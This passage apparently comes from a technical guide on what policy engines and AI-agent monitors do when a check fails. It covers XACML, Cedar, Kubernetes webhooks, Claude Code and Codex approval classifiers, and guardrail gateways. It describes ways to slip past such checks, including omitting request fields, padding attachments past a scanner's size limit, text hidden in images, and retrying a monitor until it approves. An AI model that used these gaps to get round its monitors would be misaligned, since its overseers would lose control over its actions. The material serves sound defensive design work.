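Permit-unless-deny fails open. Deny-unless-permit is cautious only when nothing has granted permission, because a single Permit overrides every other result, including an explicit Deny. If the shop combined its permission policy and its sales-freeze rule this way, the deletion would go ahead even if the calendar's server was down or the calendar showed a freeze.

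A developer can get a definite answer without this weakness by nesting the two combining algorithms. Deny-overrides first combines the checks, and deny-unless-permit then converts that single result to Permit or Deny. If one rule returns Permit and a Deny rule fails to evaluate, the inner result is Indeterminate and the outer result is Deny. The enforcement point receives an ordinary denial, so the engine needs to log the inner result for anyone to find the fault.

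XACML's *obligations* will not do this logging. An obligation is an instruction in a policy that the enforcement point must follow when it carries out the decision, such as writing to an audit log. The engine does not pass on obligations from a policy whose result is Indeterminate, so an obligation to record every use of the sales-freeze policy would log nothing when the policy failed.

If an engine returns NotApplicable or Indeterminate, the standard doesn't define how a basic enforcement point should behave. Li and colleagues describe two other types, one that denies in both cases and one that permits in both. None of the three types is specified to allow an action when no policy applies and block it when a policy has failed, so a developer who wants that behaviour has to write it.

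### Cedar ignores a policy that fails

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests, and it evaluates to true, false or an error. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine denies a request if any forbid policy is true. Otherwise it allows the request if any permit policy is true, and denies it if none is. A policy that ends in an error does not affect the decision, but the engine lists the error in the diagnostics it returns with the decision.

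Skipping a failed permit policy is cautious, because the request then needs another permit to succeed. Skipping a failed forbid policy removes an objection. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) works through an example with two policies:

- The first permits anyone to connect to any endpoint.
- The second forbids connections to the admin endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork == true`.

The application sets `viaAdminNetwork` to true when a request comes from the admin network and omits the field otherwise. When someone outside the admin network requests the admin endpoint, evaluating the second policy causes an error because the field is missing. Cedar skips that policy and returns Allow because the first policy permits the connection.

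This is an extreme case of the earlier pattern, in which failures are more common among harmful actions than harmless ones. The forbid policy evaluates without error for every request from the admin network, which it was never meant to stop, and fails for every request from outside. Its author could test it from the admin network for months without seeing an error. XACML's deny-overrides would return Indeterminate for the same request, because the failed policy could have denied it.

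Cedar's designers considered denying a request whenever any policy fails. They rejected this because an application that works with 100 policies could start denying every request after someone adds a 101st that contains an error. They also point out that an application can read the diagnostics and override the decision, whereas a built-in denial would leave it less choice.

The outage they describe is a serious risk, but it is a weaker objection to a rule that stops a request only when a *forbid* policy fails. Under that rule, a failed permit would do no more damage than it does now. Cedar also evaluates a policy's conditions only if the request matches the policy's *scope* (the users, actions and resources it covers), and scope matching can't produce an error. A faulty forbid scoped to the admin endpoint would therefore block only requests for that endpoint, though one with an unrestricted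 scope could still block every request. An application can adopt this rule today, because the diagnostics identify the failed policies and the application can look up which of them are forb*policies*.

To prevent the error, One Cloud Please suggests always setting the field, or having the policy test for it first with `context has viaAdminNetwork`. However, the corrected policy in that post also drops the restriction to the admin endpoint, so copying it unchanged would forbid every action from outside the admin network. A more general remedy is a schema, which declares the fields that each request can contain. Cedar's validator then rejects any policy that reads an optional field without testing for it. Policies that pass validation do not fail at run time if the requests and data also conform to the schema.

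A schema also catches errors that ordinary use would not reveal. In another of One Cloud Please's examples, a policy permits logins from the primary site or by an emergency account, but its author misspelled the field that marks the account. While the primary site is up, the first half of the condition is true, so Cedar never evaluates the second. The policy fails only when somebody needs the emergency account, and Cedar then denies the login.

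Version 0.55.0 of Cerbos, a competing policy engine, adds a strict mode in which errors in a policy's conditions cause denials instead of silent skips.

### Cedar in front of agent tools

Two AWS products apply Cedar to the tool calls of AI agents, and they document failures differently. *Cedar Authorization* describes a component of Strands Agents, AWS's open-source kit for building agents, that turns each tool call into a Cedar request with the tool's name as the action and the arguments in the context. The component denies the call whenever the Cedar engine fails or a policy evaluates to an error. Cedar's designers rejected this behaviour as a default.

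Developers can still make it fail open at an earlier stage. Before Cedar runs, their own code looks up the user's identity and adds facts such as the user's role. If that code crashes, the `on_error` setting determines what happens. The default, "throw", passes the exception to the caller; "deny" stops the call; and "proceed" lets the call run.

Strands Agents also advises against a policy that forbids deployment in "production". Such a policy would let the call through if the request omitted the environment or gave it as "prod". A policy that permits deployment only in "staging" and "dev" denies the call in both cases.

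Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, another AWS product, is a platform for running agents. Its gateway evaluates policies before it passes on a tool call. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway denies the call if any forbid policy matches, allows it if a permit policy matches and no forbid policy does, and denies it otherwise. This algorithm has no step for a policy that ends in an error, so it doesn't settle whether AgentCore skips a forbid policy that fails this way, as Cedar does, or stops the call.

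AgentCore reports some evaluation failures to the caller separately from policy denials. AWS's *Errors* lists HTTP status 403 for a denial by the policy engine and 500 for an internal error. In *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine*, a developer named Jinno describes an internal error with the message "Policy evaluation failed for list tools". Jinno first took it for a policy denial, then noticed that a denial has a different error type. The message does not show what AgentCore does when a single forbid policy fails to evaluate and a permit policy matches.

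The question matters more now that AgentCore's policies can depend on more than the request. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, developers write them in Dogwood, a language that accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds two kinds of condition. A *guardrail condition* uses a score that a classifier computes during the evaluation, such as one for suspected prompt attacks. A *temporal condition* depends on what the agent did earlier in the session.

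A guardrail condition can fail for reasons unrelated to the policy's text. For instance, Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* notes that the gateway needs a separate permission to call the classifier. AWS analyses the whole policy set when a developer attaches it to a gateway and refuses the operation if it finds logical errors, but no analysis of the text can predict an outage. InfoQ (2026) also reports that the formal analysis available for plain Cedar is unavailable for policy sets with temporal conditions.

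A developer who relies on AgentCore should therefore test this case. On a test gateway, the developer could put a forbid policy with a guardrail condition alongside a broad permit policy, remove the gateway's permission to call the classifier, and check whether the tool call goes through.

### Authorizers in a chain

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, checks each request to its control server using an ordered list of *authorizers*. Each one returns allow, deny or no opinion. The server applies the first allow or deny and skips the remaining authorizers. If they all return no opinion, the server denies the request. The built-in authorizer for role-based permissions (RBAC) has no deny rules, so it returns either allow or no opinion.

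An authorizer can also be a *webhook*, a service that the server calls over the network. Its reply format makes the three answers easy to confuse, because `allowed: false` alone means "no opinion". To refuse the request, the webhook must also include `denied: true`.

The network call can fail, and Kubernetes requires the administrator to choose what happens then through the `failurePolicy` setting, which has no default in the current configuration format. "NoOpinion" passes the request to the next authorizer, and "Deny" stops it. Admission webhooks, which examine requests at a later stage, have a separate failure setting.

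"NoOpinion" records a failure as an abstention, which is a collapse. Whether this is safe depends on what the webhook can do and where it stands in the list:

| Webhook | If it fails with "NoOpinion" | If it fails with "Deny" |
|---|---|---|
| Can only allow, others follow | Safe: the request loses one chance of approval | Blocks requests that later authorizers would have allowed |
| Can deny, others follow | Unsafe: a later authorizer may allow what the webhook would have denied | Safe, but an outage stops every request that reaches the webhook |
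| Last in the list | Safe: nothing has allowed the request, so the server denies it | The same result |

The first row corresponds to XACML's Indeterminate{P} and the second to Indeterminate{D}. If the shop used such a chain, with the monitor first and the permission policy second, a monitor timeout treated as "NoOpinion" would let the permission policy approve the deletion on its own.

The order of the list can also keep a working check from running. If an administrator lists RBAC before a webhook that can deny requests, the server never calls the webhook for requests that RBAC allows. A strict failure policy won't help, because the webhook has not failed.

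XACML has a similar combining algorithm, *first-applicable*, which takes the first result other than NotApplicable. Any failure ends the evaluation with Indeterminate. Li and colleagues consider this too strict when a Permit rule fails and the next rule returns Permit, because the answer would have been Permit whether or not the failed rule applied.

### When the test of applicability fails

A policy engine has to run a test before it can report "not applicable", and that test can fail. Suppose the shop has a policy for production databases that denies all deletions. The engine has to look up the database in an inventory to find out whether the policy applies. If the inventory is down, reporting "not applicable" would be a guess.

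In XACML, a policy's *target* is the test of whether the policy applies. If the engine can't evaluate the target, the OASIS standard requires it to evaluate the policy's contents anyway, to find out what the policy would have decided. If the contents give Deny, the policy's value is Indeterminate{D}, and if they give Permit, it is Indeterminate{P}. If none of the rules inside apply, the value is NotApplicable, because the target could not have changed the result. For the shop's deletion, the contents give Deny, so a Permit from another policy can't decide the result.

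This protection works only if the engine detects missing information. By default, XACML treats a missing attribute, such as the database's environment, as an empty collection rather than an error. A Deny rule that checks for "production" then finds no match and returns NotApplicable. The policy author has to set `MustBePresent` to true for the rule to return Indeterminate instead. The engine can then identify the missing attribute, and the enforcement point can resend the request with the value included.

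Kubernetes lets administrators limit a webhook with `matchConditions`, a list of expressions that must all be true for the server to call it. If any expression is false, the server skips the webhook, even if another expression fails to evaluate. This is correct because one false condition shows that the webhook does not apply. If an expression fails to evaluate and none is false, the server follows `failurePolicy`. The same setting covers network failures, so an administrator who chooses "NoOpinion" with only those in mind also applies it to mistakes in the conditions.

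Claude Code handles the problem more simply. Its hooks can have an `if` filter, such as the one described earlier that selects only `rm` commands. If Claude Code can't parse a command well enough to apply the filter, it runs the hook. The hook can then examine the command itself, so a failed filter usually causes just one unnecessary run of a script. This is a good default when the check uses little compute and can recognise commands outside its scope, but not when the hook relies on the filter to choose commands and denies every one it receives.

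### Counting votes

Some developers may prefer to ask several monitors and follow the majority. Li and colleagues define two versions of this rule. Under *weak majority*, permission requires more votes for it than against it. Under *strong permit majority*, more than half of all the policies must vote for it.

Suppose the shop asks three monitors about the deletion. One answers "allow" and the other two time out. Weak majority counts one vote to none and allows the deletion. Strong permit majority requires two "allow" votes, so it blocks the deletion. Filling in the missing votes shows that the result is undecided, because both absent monitors could have voted against. If two monitors had answered "allow" and only one had timed out, the majority would have been certain, because the third vote could not have changed it.

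Software that computes the majority over the answers it received uses the weak version, though its developer may not have chosen it deliberately. As monitors fail, fewer votes are needed for approval, until a single one is enough.

### The logic behind the rules

In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, a statement is true, false or unknown. "A or B" is true if A is true, whatever B is, but unknown if A is false and B is unknown. If A is "the first check denies" and B is "the second check denies", this rule explains why one Deny settles the result while a failed check may leave it open. Kubernetes follows Kleene's rule for "and" when it combines match conditions.

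Kleene's "unknown" suits a failed check but not an inapplicable one. When the path rule finds no file in a command, the rule definitely does not deny that command. Recording this result as "unknown" would prevent the shop from definitely approving any command that names no file.

Nuel Belnap's logic has four values: true, false, neither and both. *Access Control via Belnap Logic* (Bruns and Huth, 2011) builds a policy language on it. "Neither" represents a policy that gives no answer, and "both" represents a conflict, which a higher-level policy can resolve later. None of the four values is reserved for a crash. A crashed check has supplied no evidence for or against the action, so a developer could easily record it as "neither", which would make it indistinguishable from an abstention.

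Li and colleagues avoid this by treating an error as a set of possible values. A completed check has one value, while a failed Permit rule has two possible values, Permit and NotApplicable. XACML's letters in braces are based on this idea.

The method is still imperfect when two checks depend on the same missing fact. Suppose one rule permits the agent's action if the database is in production, another permits it if the database is not, and the inventory is down. Each rule could have returned Permit or NotApplicable, so XACML reports Indeterminate{P}. But one of the two rules must apply, so the correct answer is Permit. Crampton, Morisset and Zannone showed in *On Missing Attributes in Access Control* (2015) that the decisions XACML reports do not always match those the missing attributes could produce.

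In that example the mistake is on the cautious side. A missing fact is more dangerous when it produces no error, as with XACML's empty collections. The requester may control which facts are present. If a policy denies access to people below a certain income, a requester who omits their income can turn a denial into an error, and a rule that skips errors then turns that error into permission.

An agent's own history can have gaps too. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a policy that forbids a transfer of funds if another transfer finished in the last minute. AgentCore records a call's completion after a short delay, so the history might not yet show the first transfer if the agent sends a second immediately afterward. The forbid policy would then evaluate without error but not apply, leaving the decision to the permit policy.

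### A combining rule for the shop

The shop could adapt deny-overrides to its three checks, but it should let only the permission policy grant permission and use the other two checks only to deny it. The monitor's "allow" means only that it detected no problem, yet under deny-overrides a single Permit authorises an action unless another check denies it. If no rule in the permission policy covered table deletion, the monitor's "allow" would authorise the deletion by itself.

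XACML also has no place for an undecided monitor. The shop needs one, because a person may be able to resolve the monitor's doubt, whereas a failed check calls for a retry or a repair. With both changes, the rule has four steps, and the first that fits gives the result:

1. If any check denies the action, or the permission policy completes without allowing it, the result is "deny".
2. If any check failed, the result is "could not be checked".
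3. If any check is undecided, the result is "undecided".
4. Otherwise, the result is "allow".

The second step can ignore the difference between kinds of failure because each of the three checks can stop the action. If the shop added a check that could only grant permission, it would need XACML's distinction again.

| Permission policy | Path rule | Monitor | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Not applicable | Allow | Allow |
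| Allow | Not applicable | Undecided | Undecided |
| Allow | Not applicable | Failed | Could not be checked |
| Deny | Not applicable | Failed | Deny |
| Not applicable | Not applicable | Allow | Deny |
| Failed | Not applicable | Allow | Could not be checked |

The deletion of `orders_old` is in the third row, so its result is "Could not be checked". The software's failure handler then receives the monitor's record of a timeout that a retry may resolve, and determines whether the command runs.

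## What to do with an action that could not be checked

The shop's monitor timed out, so the deletion of `orders_old` still lacks a check that it needs. Failing open and failing closed are the simplest responses, but the enforcement point has six to choose from:

- *Run* the action without the missing check.
- *Block* it and tell the agent that it will not run.
- *Retry* the check.
- *Send it to another check*, such as a monitor from a different provider.
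- *Ask a person*.
- *Hold* it until the check works again, while the agent does other work.

Which one fits depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The path rule finds no file name in the command | Let the other checks decide |
| Undecided | The monitor cannot tell whether "old tables" includes `orders_old` | Ask the developer |
| Temporary failure | The monitor times out or reaches a rate limit | Retry, then ask or hold |
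| Permanent failure | The provider's filter refuses this transcript every time | Send it to another check, or ask |
| Never started | The monitor's settings name a model that does not exist | Hold or block every action that needs the monitor, and alert whoever maintains it |

Retrying makes sense when the evaluation failed, but not when the monitor returned an undecided result. A language model can answer differently each time, so an enforcement point that repeats the question until it gets an "allow" will eventually get one by chance. If the monitor has a 20% chance of approving a doubtful command on each attempt, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one approval.

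A retry should also repeat only the check, not the action, because a second evaluation normally changes nothing, but a second deletion or payment might. For example, if the connection drops after the model has completed a tool call, Anthropic's Claude Code does not resend the request, because that could run the same call twice.

A backup check helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. Two monitors on one provider's servers will both fail if those servers go down. A different model may accept a transcript that the first refuses, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with the medical passages that Sonnet refused. The backup can also be a crude rule that permits only commands that read data.

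An action on hold can go out of date. During an hour-long monitor outage, the developer may start using `orders_old` again, so the enforcement point should repeat all three checks before it runs the command. Similarly, if a hook alters a call's input after Anthropic's server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the call because the review does not cover the altered input.

### Running, blocking or asking

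As with the three-way gate, a harmful action takes up 1,000 minutes of staff time, a mistaken block takes 10 and a question takes 2. But the probability of harm must now be conditional on the check having failed. If the check is equally likely to fail on harmful and harmless actions, this probability stays at the base rate of 0.1%. In the earlier illustration, where the monitor failed 20 times as often on harmful actions as on harmless ones, it was about 2%.

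| Probability of harm after a failure | Run | Block | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 9.99 | 2 | Run |
| 2% | 20 | 9.8 | 2 | Ask |

If nobody is available to answer, the choice is between running the action (failing open) and blocking it (failing closed). Failing open has the lower expected loss when the probability is below about 1%, and failing closed does when it is higher.

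The 1,000-minute figure applies only to deleting a production table. If the worst an action can do is overwrite a scratch file that takes 20 minutes to recreate, a 2% probability of harm means an expected loss of 0.4 minutes. A single failure setting for the whole monitor will therefore be wrong for some of the actions it checks.

These figures assume that the reviewer is always right. If an action has a 2% chance of being harmful and the reviewer stops 90% of harmful actions, the expected time lost by asking rises from 2 minutes to 4, which is still less than for the other choices. If the reviewer stops only 13.6% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the expected loss from asking is about 19 minutes, and the shop should block the action instead.

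A retry can lose less time than any of these. Suppose it takes 0.2 minutes, and a working monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and never objects to a harmless one. At a 2% probability of harm, relying on a completed evaluation loses an average of one minute to missed harm, while asking a question takes two minutes. It is then worth retrying once, and asking only if the retry fails, if the retry has more than a 20% chance of succeeding.

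If the retry also fails, the action may deserve more suspicion than before, because failures caused by the content of a transcript tend to recur. In the earlier illustration, the monitor failed on 9,990 harmless actions and 200 harmful ones. Suppose a retry succeeds for 90% of the harmless actions but only 10% of the harmful ones. (These shares are invented.)

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
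| Failed the first time | 9,990 | 200 |
| Failed again | 999 | 180 |

The probability of harm after two failures is 180/1,179, or about 15%. Blocking now loses 8.5 minutes, while asking the reviewer who stops 90% of harmful actions loses about 17, so the shop should block. Retrying has reduced the number of cases that need a decision by almost 90%.

### How many questions a person can answer

If the shop's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and the monitor fails on 1% of them, asking a reviewer about every failure means 100 questions, or 200 minutes of work at two minutes each. One person could manage that, but failures do not arrive evenly. If the agents work ten hours a day and the monitor is down for one of them, the reviewer gets 1,000 questions, which would take more than 33 hours to answer.

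Asking a person therefore suits scattered failures but not an outage. As the queue grows, the agent's waiting adds to the time each question takes up, and once that time exceeds about 9.9 minutes, asking is never the best choice. During an outage, the shop would do better to hold risky actions and let the agent continue with work that needs no check. Anthropic similarly advises users to switch to read-only work if a classifier still does not respond after several retries, and to try the blocked action again afterwards.

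A long queue also affects the quality of people's answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The 97% alone does not prove that people approve without reading, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment are better evidence that they do.

The shop can reduce the number of questions by reducing the number of actions that need the monitor. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI's staff use Codex, its coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed a review. The rest stayed inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach. If the shop had a similar sandbox and 1% of its reviews failed, its staff would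 face about seven questions a day instead of 100. The proportions depend heavily on the task and on how much the sandbox permits.

### Why a check might fail open

A check that every action must pass can bring down the system it protects. Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes such a case at Jetstack, a company that ran Kubernetes clusters for its customers. Jetstack had connected a policy engine, Open Policy Agent, as an admission webhook, so the cluster's control servers queried it before accepting changes. During a routine upgrade of a development cluster shared by many teams, the policy engine was not responding.

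1. As it started up, one of the control servers tried to update a configuration object.
2. The update needed the webhook's answer and timed out.
3. Without the update, the control server could not pass its health check. It crashed and restarted repeatedly, which halted the upgrade.
4. The cluster's interface became unreliable, so the machines that ran the teams' applications could not report their health.
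5. Google's automatic repair system destroyed and recreated those machines in a loop, and every team lost service.

The policy covered only two types of object, and the configuration object was neither, so a working webhook would have allowed the update. The repair system then made a similar mistake. Google counts a machine as unhealthy if it has reported nothing for about ten minutes, so the system treated these machines as unhealthy when their reports could not get through.

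In this case a mistaken block did far more harm than a ten-minute delay. It also obstructed the repair, because Jetstack's engineers had to delete the webhook's registration through the same unreliable interface. The best argument for failing open is that blocking an action by mistake can do more damage than the actions the check was meant to prevent.

However, failing open might not have been enough. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes a `failurePolicy` setting, which determines what happens to a request when the webhook call fails. The default, "Fail", rejects the request, while "Ignore" lets it continue. Egan does not say which setting Jetstack's webhook used. Even with "Ignore", the control server waits until the webhook's time limit expires, which takes 10 seconds by default and can take up to 30. A program with a shorter time limit may abandon its request before then.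 Kubernetes recommends setting a short limit for the webhook.

Defenders of failing closed can point to Jetstack's later changes. Jetstack limited the webhook to the two types of object and the parts of the cluster where the policy applied, and added a probe that restarts the policy engine when it stops responding. An outage of the webhook would then stop only changes that the policy was supposed to check. Kubernetes also documents a "breakglass" exemption, which lets users with a special permission skip the webhook so that they can make repairs while the check is down. The agent should not have this permission, because it could then skip the check at any time.

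### Why a check might fail closed

If a check fails open, meaning it allows any action it cannot evaluate, an attacker can bypass it by making it fail. When an attacker has caused the failure, the probability of harm could be far above the 1% at which blocking starts to have the lower expected loss.

Accidental outages are also a reason to fail closed when an agent works unattended. If the monitor goes down at midnight and fails open, the agent may take thousands of unchecked actions before anyone arrives, including some it may not be able to undo, such as deleting a table. If the monitor fails closed, the operator loses a night's work, which the agent can do the next day.

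People remove checks that get in their way. Trębacz and colleagues report that some Codex users, frustrated with approval prompts, choose Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, while others write overly broad exceptions. A sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with `python`. Anthropic reports that in mid-2026, before automatic review became Claude Code's default, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

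That evidence concerns prompts rather than broken checks, but a monitor that often stops work because of its own faults would give users the same motive to switch it off. If the monitor instead fails open on 1% of actions, it still checks the other 99%, which it can't do once users have switched it off.

The case for failing closed is stronger for an action such as deleting a production table, because the damage is large and hard to reverse, while a delay does little harm. This assumes that the check covers only what it needs to and rarely fails. If the agent can easily undo an action, an operator can accept failing open, as long as somebody finds out that the check did not run.

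### Defaults in current products

Anthropic's Claude Code lets an action continue after most hook failures. The `onFailure` setting, available since version 2.1.295, can make a command hook or a web hook block the action instead. It covers hooks that do not start, exceed their time limit or return invalid output. It does not apply to hooks that call a tool on a server, and if that server is not connected, the action continues.

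There are exceptions in both directions:

- A hook that times out before a switch to another model blocks the switch.
- A callback hook from Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, blocks the tool call if it times out.
- `onFailure` has no effect on a Stop hook. Blocking there would send Claude back to work, and Claude cannot repair a hook that won't run.
- On Windows without Git Bash, a failed command hook on a tool call can block the call even if the user has not set `onFailure`. If the user later installs Git for Windows, the same hook starts to fail open.

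Because of the last exception, installing an unrelated program can change a security default, so anyone who uses a hook to enforce a policy should set `onFailure` explicitly. The general default is easier to understand, because many hooks only format code or write logs, and a call whose hook has failed still goes through Claude Code's ordinary permission rules.

Google distinguishes outages from most configuration errors. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips Model Armor and continues with the unscreened text if the filter service is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. In the mode that blocks violations, it still reports faults such as missing permissions or an exceeded quota. This division is sensible because an outage usually ends by itself, but a missing permission lasts until somebody fixes it.

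The platform also skips screening in regions where Model Armor is not available, until Google extends the service there, and this case is on the wrong side of that division. If Model Armor is available but the customer's template is missing from the region, the request fails with an error.

Algolia, a search company that also offers AI agents, uses a language model as a guardrail to screen users' messages and agents' replies. If that model times out, returns an error or reaches a rate limit, Algolia lets the text through unchecked so that the outage does not disrupt the agent. It does the same for lasting faults, such as an expired key or a wrong model name. Algolia's test area displays an error in these cases, but production does not. A developer can test a guardrail successfully, deploy it, and get no error when its key expires a month later.

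LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, can also call Model Armor, but its default is the opposite of the one on Google's own platform. According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, a Model Armor error blocks the request unless the operator sets `fail_on_error` to false.

Attachments show why one setting is not enough. When an attachment is only a link, LiteLLM has no content to send for scanning. An operator who relies on links could set `fail_on_error` to false, but this would also let through documents above Model Armor's 4 MB limit, documents that LiteLLM cannot decode, and everything else during an outage. An attacker could then avoid the scan by padding a file to 5 MB. LiteLLM has a separate setting, `skip_unscannable_attachments`, which lets links through but still blocks oversized documents and requests for which Model Armor returns an error.

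Images in the request pass unscanned under either setting because Model Armor's document scanner does not support them. In effect, LiteLLM treats an image as "not applicable" and an oversized document as an evaluation failure. Text inside an image can therefore reach the model without being checked.

The check described in LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* blocks by default when its service is unavailable. The operator can change this to "allow", but configuration errors always block. The check in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* fails open by default, so an operator who replaces one with the other and keeps the defaults also changes what happens during an outage.

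| Check, with default settings | Check unreachable or too slow | Faulty configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hook on a tool call (most cases) | Continues | Continues |
| Model Armor in Google's platform, blocking mode | Continues | Reports an error |
| Algolia guardrail | Continues | Continues |
| Model Armor through LiteLLM | Blocks | Blocks |
| Prisma AIRS through LiteLLM | Blocks | Blocks |

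### When an approval classifier is unavailable

Claude Code and Codex can both use a model in place of a person to approve risky actions. Neither runs an action just because that model has failed. Nobody else has approved the action at that point, which is a reason to handle failures more strictly than with an optional hook.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the response depends on why there is no verdict. Anthropic documents these cases for classifier requests that Claude Code sends itself:

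| Cause | What happens to the action | Would a retry help? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded, unreachable or too slow | It does not run | Often, after a few seconds |
| Claude Code cannot read the classifier's answer | It does not run | Usually |
| A separate safety filter refuses the conversation | It does not run | No, because the same content triggers the filter again |
| The conversation is too long, and Claude Code cannot shorten it | The user decides, or it does not run if nobody is there to ask | Only with a shorter conversation |

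When the safety filter refuses the conversation, Claude receives a message that the refusal is not a judgement about the action and that it should move on to other tasks. The refusal also does not count towards the limit of 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, after which auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Before version 2.1.225, these refusals did count, and Claude received the same message as for a genuine block. Because the system fails closed, this did not let any unchecked action run, but Claude could not tell a fault in the review from an objection to its command.

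Failing closed can also turn a small fault into a complete stop. In Claude Code before version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action it checked until something renewed the token. Claude Code now renews the token and retries once.

In many sessions, Anthropic's server reviews actions as part of the main model's requests. If the server does not review the session at all, which can happen when a company's gateway removes the request for review, Claude Code switches to its own classifier requests. If the server reviews the session but gives no verdict on a particular action, Claude Code denies that action. The denial message indicates whether one retry could help, and Claude Code sometimes waits before the next attempt. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code normally stops the turn so that the agent does not keep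 retrying while the service is broken.

Anthropic makes an exception for work that is already done. When Claude delegates a task to a *subagent*, the classifier reviews the subagent's work and report after it finishes. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. Blocking the report would not undo the subagent's actions, but the note only helps if Claude follows it.

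Codex also fails closed. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex does not run an action if it cannot build the reviewer's prompt, if the review session fails, or if it cannot parse the reviewer's answer. A timeout also stops the action but has its own status, "Timed out", separate from "Denied".

The status reported to the agent affects what it does next. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that after a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround, and to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. An agent that received the denial message after a timeout might abandon a legitimate task because of a slow server, while one that received the timeout message after a denial might keep trying to do something the reviewer had rejected.

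Codex interrupts the turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten denials within the last 50 reviews. Any result other than a denial resets the consecutive count. As worded, this rule would let a timeout between two denials reset the count, even though a timeout is no evidence that the agent has changed its behavior. The limit of ten would still apply.

### The deletion of `orders_old`

The shop can combine these responses for its own monitor. The record shows a timeout that a retry may resolve, so the enforcement point waits a few seconds and calls the monitor again. If the monitor completes, the enforcement point applies the combining rule to its finding as usual.

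If the monitor times out again, the enforcement point shows the developer this prompt: "The monitor is not responding. Did you mean to delete `orders_old` from the production database?" A repeated timeout is weaker evidence of harm than a repeated refusal, because the timeout probably has little to do with the command.

If the developer has gone home, the command goes on hold. The agent can keep listing other tables that look unused, since reading the database does not require the monitor. If the monitor is still down after, say, ten minutes, the enforcement point stops retrying for each new action and alerts whoever maintains the monitor.

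## Cases where a failed check was read as no objection

The shop's enforcement point can retry, ask or hold because it knows that the monitor timed out. In the cases below, software lost that knowledge or ignored it, and the action went ahead as if the check had nothing to say. The two states can merge in four places:

- the *check*, which may catch its own error and report a pass
- the *transport*, which carries the check's reply back
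- the *parser*, which turns the reply into a value
- the *caller*, which is the enforcement point or any other code that acts on the value

In some of these cases, the check issued a denial, but the caller never received it in a readable form. These still count as evaluation failures because the caller had no verdict to act on. Vendors confirmed some of the faults, but others are supported only by one user's report.

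### Failures hidden by the check

A script can fail without reporting an error. An example from March 2026 appears in the issue tracker of RTK (2026), a tool whose hook rewrites an agent's shell commands before they run. A user reinstalled RTK with Homebrew, a package manager for macOS, which put the program in a directory that Claude Code does not search when it runs hooks. The hook's script could not find the program and exited with code 0. Claude Code treated this as no decision, so every command ran unmodified. RTK's hook is not a safety check, but a safety check built the same way would fail in the same way.

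RTK still worked when the user typed its name in a terminal, because the terminal searched more directories. The only sign of trouble was that the usage history had stopped growing, and the report doesn't include how long that took to notice. RTK's developers have since added a warning to the script, and the report includes a proposal to store the program's full path at installation. Ending with 0 is reasonable for a tool that only rewrites commands, since an agent is better off running unrewritten commands than none, but in a guard the same line of code switches off enforcement.

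Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also runs hooks. *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a thread on its forum, describes a guard script that denied forbidden actions when the user ran it by hand but allowed them when Cursor ran it. On Windows, Cursor placed an invisible character called a byte-order mark at the start of the JSON it sent to the script. The script could not parse this input, and its error handler returned "allow". The input in the manual test did not contain the character, so the error handler never ran.

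Cursor replied that this is a known issue and gave no date for a fix. For now, it advises users to strip the character before parsing, including in hooks that Cursor imports from Claude Code. It also explained why its `failClosed` setting had behaved inconsistently. Such a setting can only act on a failure it receives, and here the script had already replaced the failure with a well-formed approval.

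GnuTLS, a library for encrypted connections, had a similar fault for much longer. When a program connects to a website, the library checks that the site's certificate comes from a certificate authority, an organisation entitled to vouch for websites. One internal function did part of this check and returned 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. On some errors it returned a negative error code instead, and the calling code treated any number other than 0 as a pass. An attacker could therefore get a certificate accepted by crafting it to cause such an error.

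An audit for Red Hat found the fault, CVE-2014-0092, in early 2014. Press reports at the time dated the fault to 2005. A small fix made the function return 0 after an error.

### Replies lost in transport

Sometimes a check reaches a verdict, but the software that should act on it never receives it. In *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly*, a Cursor user describes this problem with hooks written in fast compiled languages such as Go and Rust. When the agent made many tool calls at the same time, Cursor sometimes received only part of a hook's output, or none of it, even though the hook had exited successfully (code 0). Some commands that the hook had denied then ran. The cause is unconfirmed, and the report doesn't include a count of how often this happens. If the report is accurate, testing a hook on one command at a time would not reveal the fault.

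Claude Code can also miss a late reply. Anthropic warns that Claude Code stops reading a hook's output shortly after the hook's own process ends, so a denial sent later by a background process does not stop the tool call. But if a script prints "allow" and then starts a background process that could still write to the same output, Claude Code blocks the call because the output may be incomplete.

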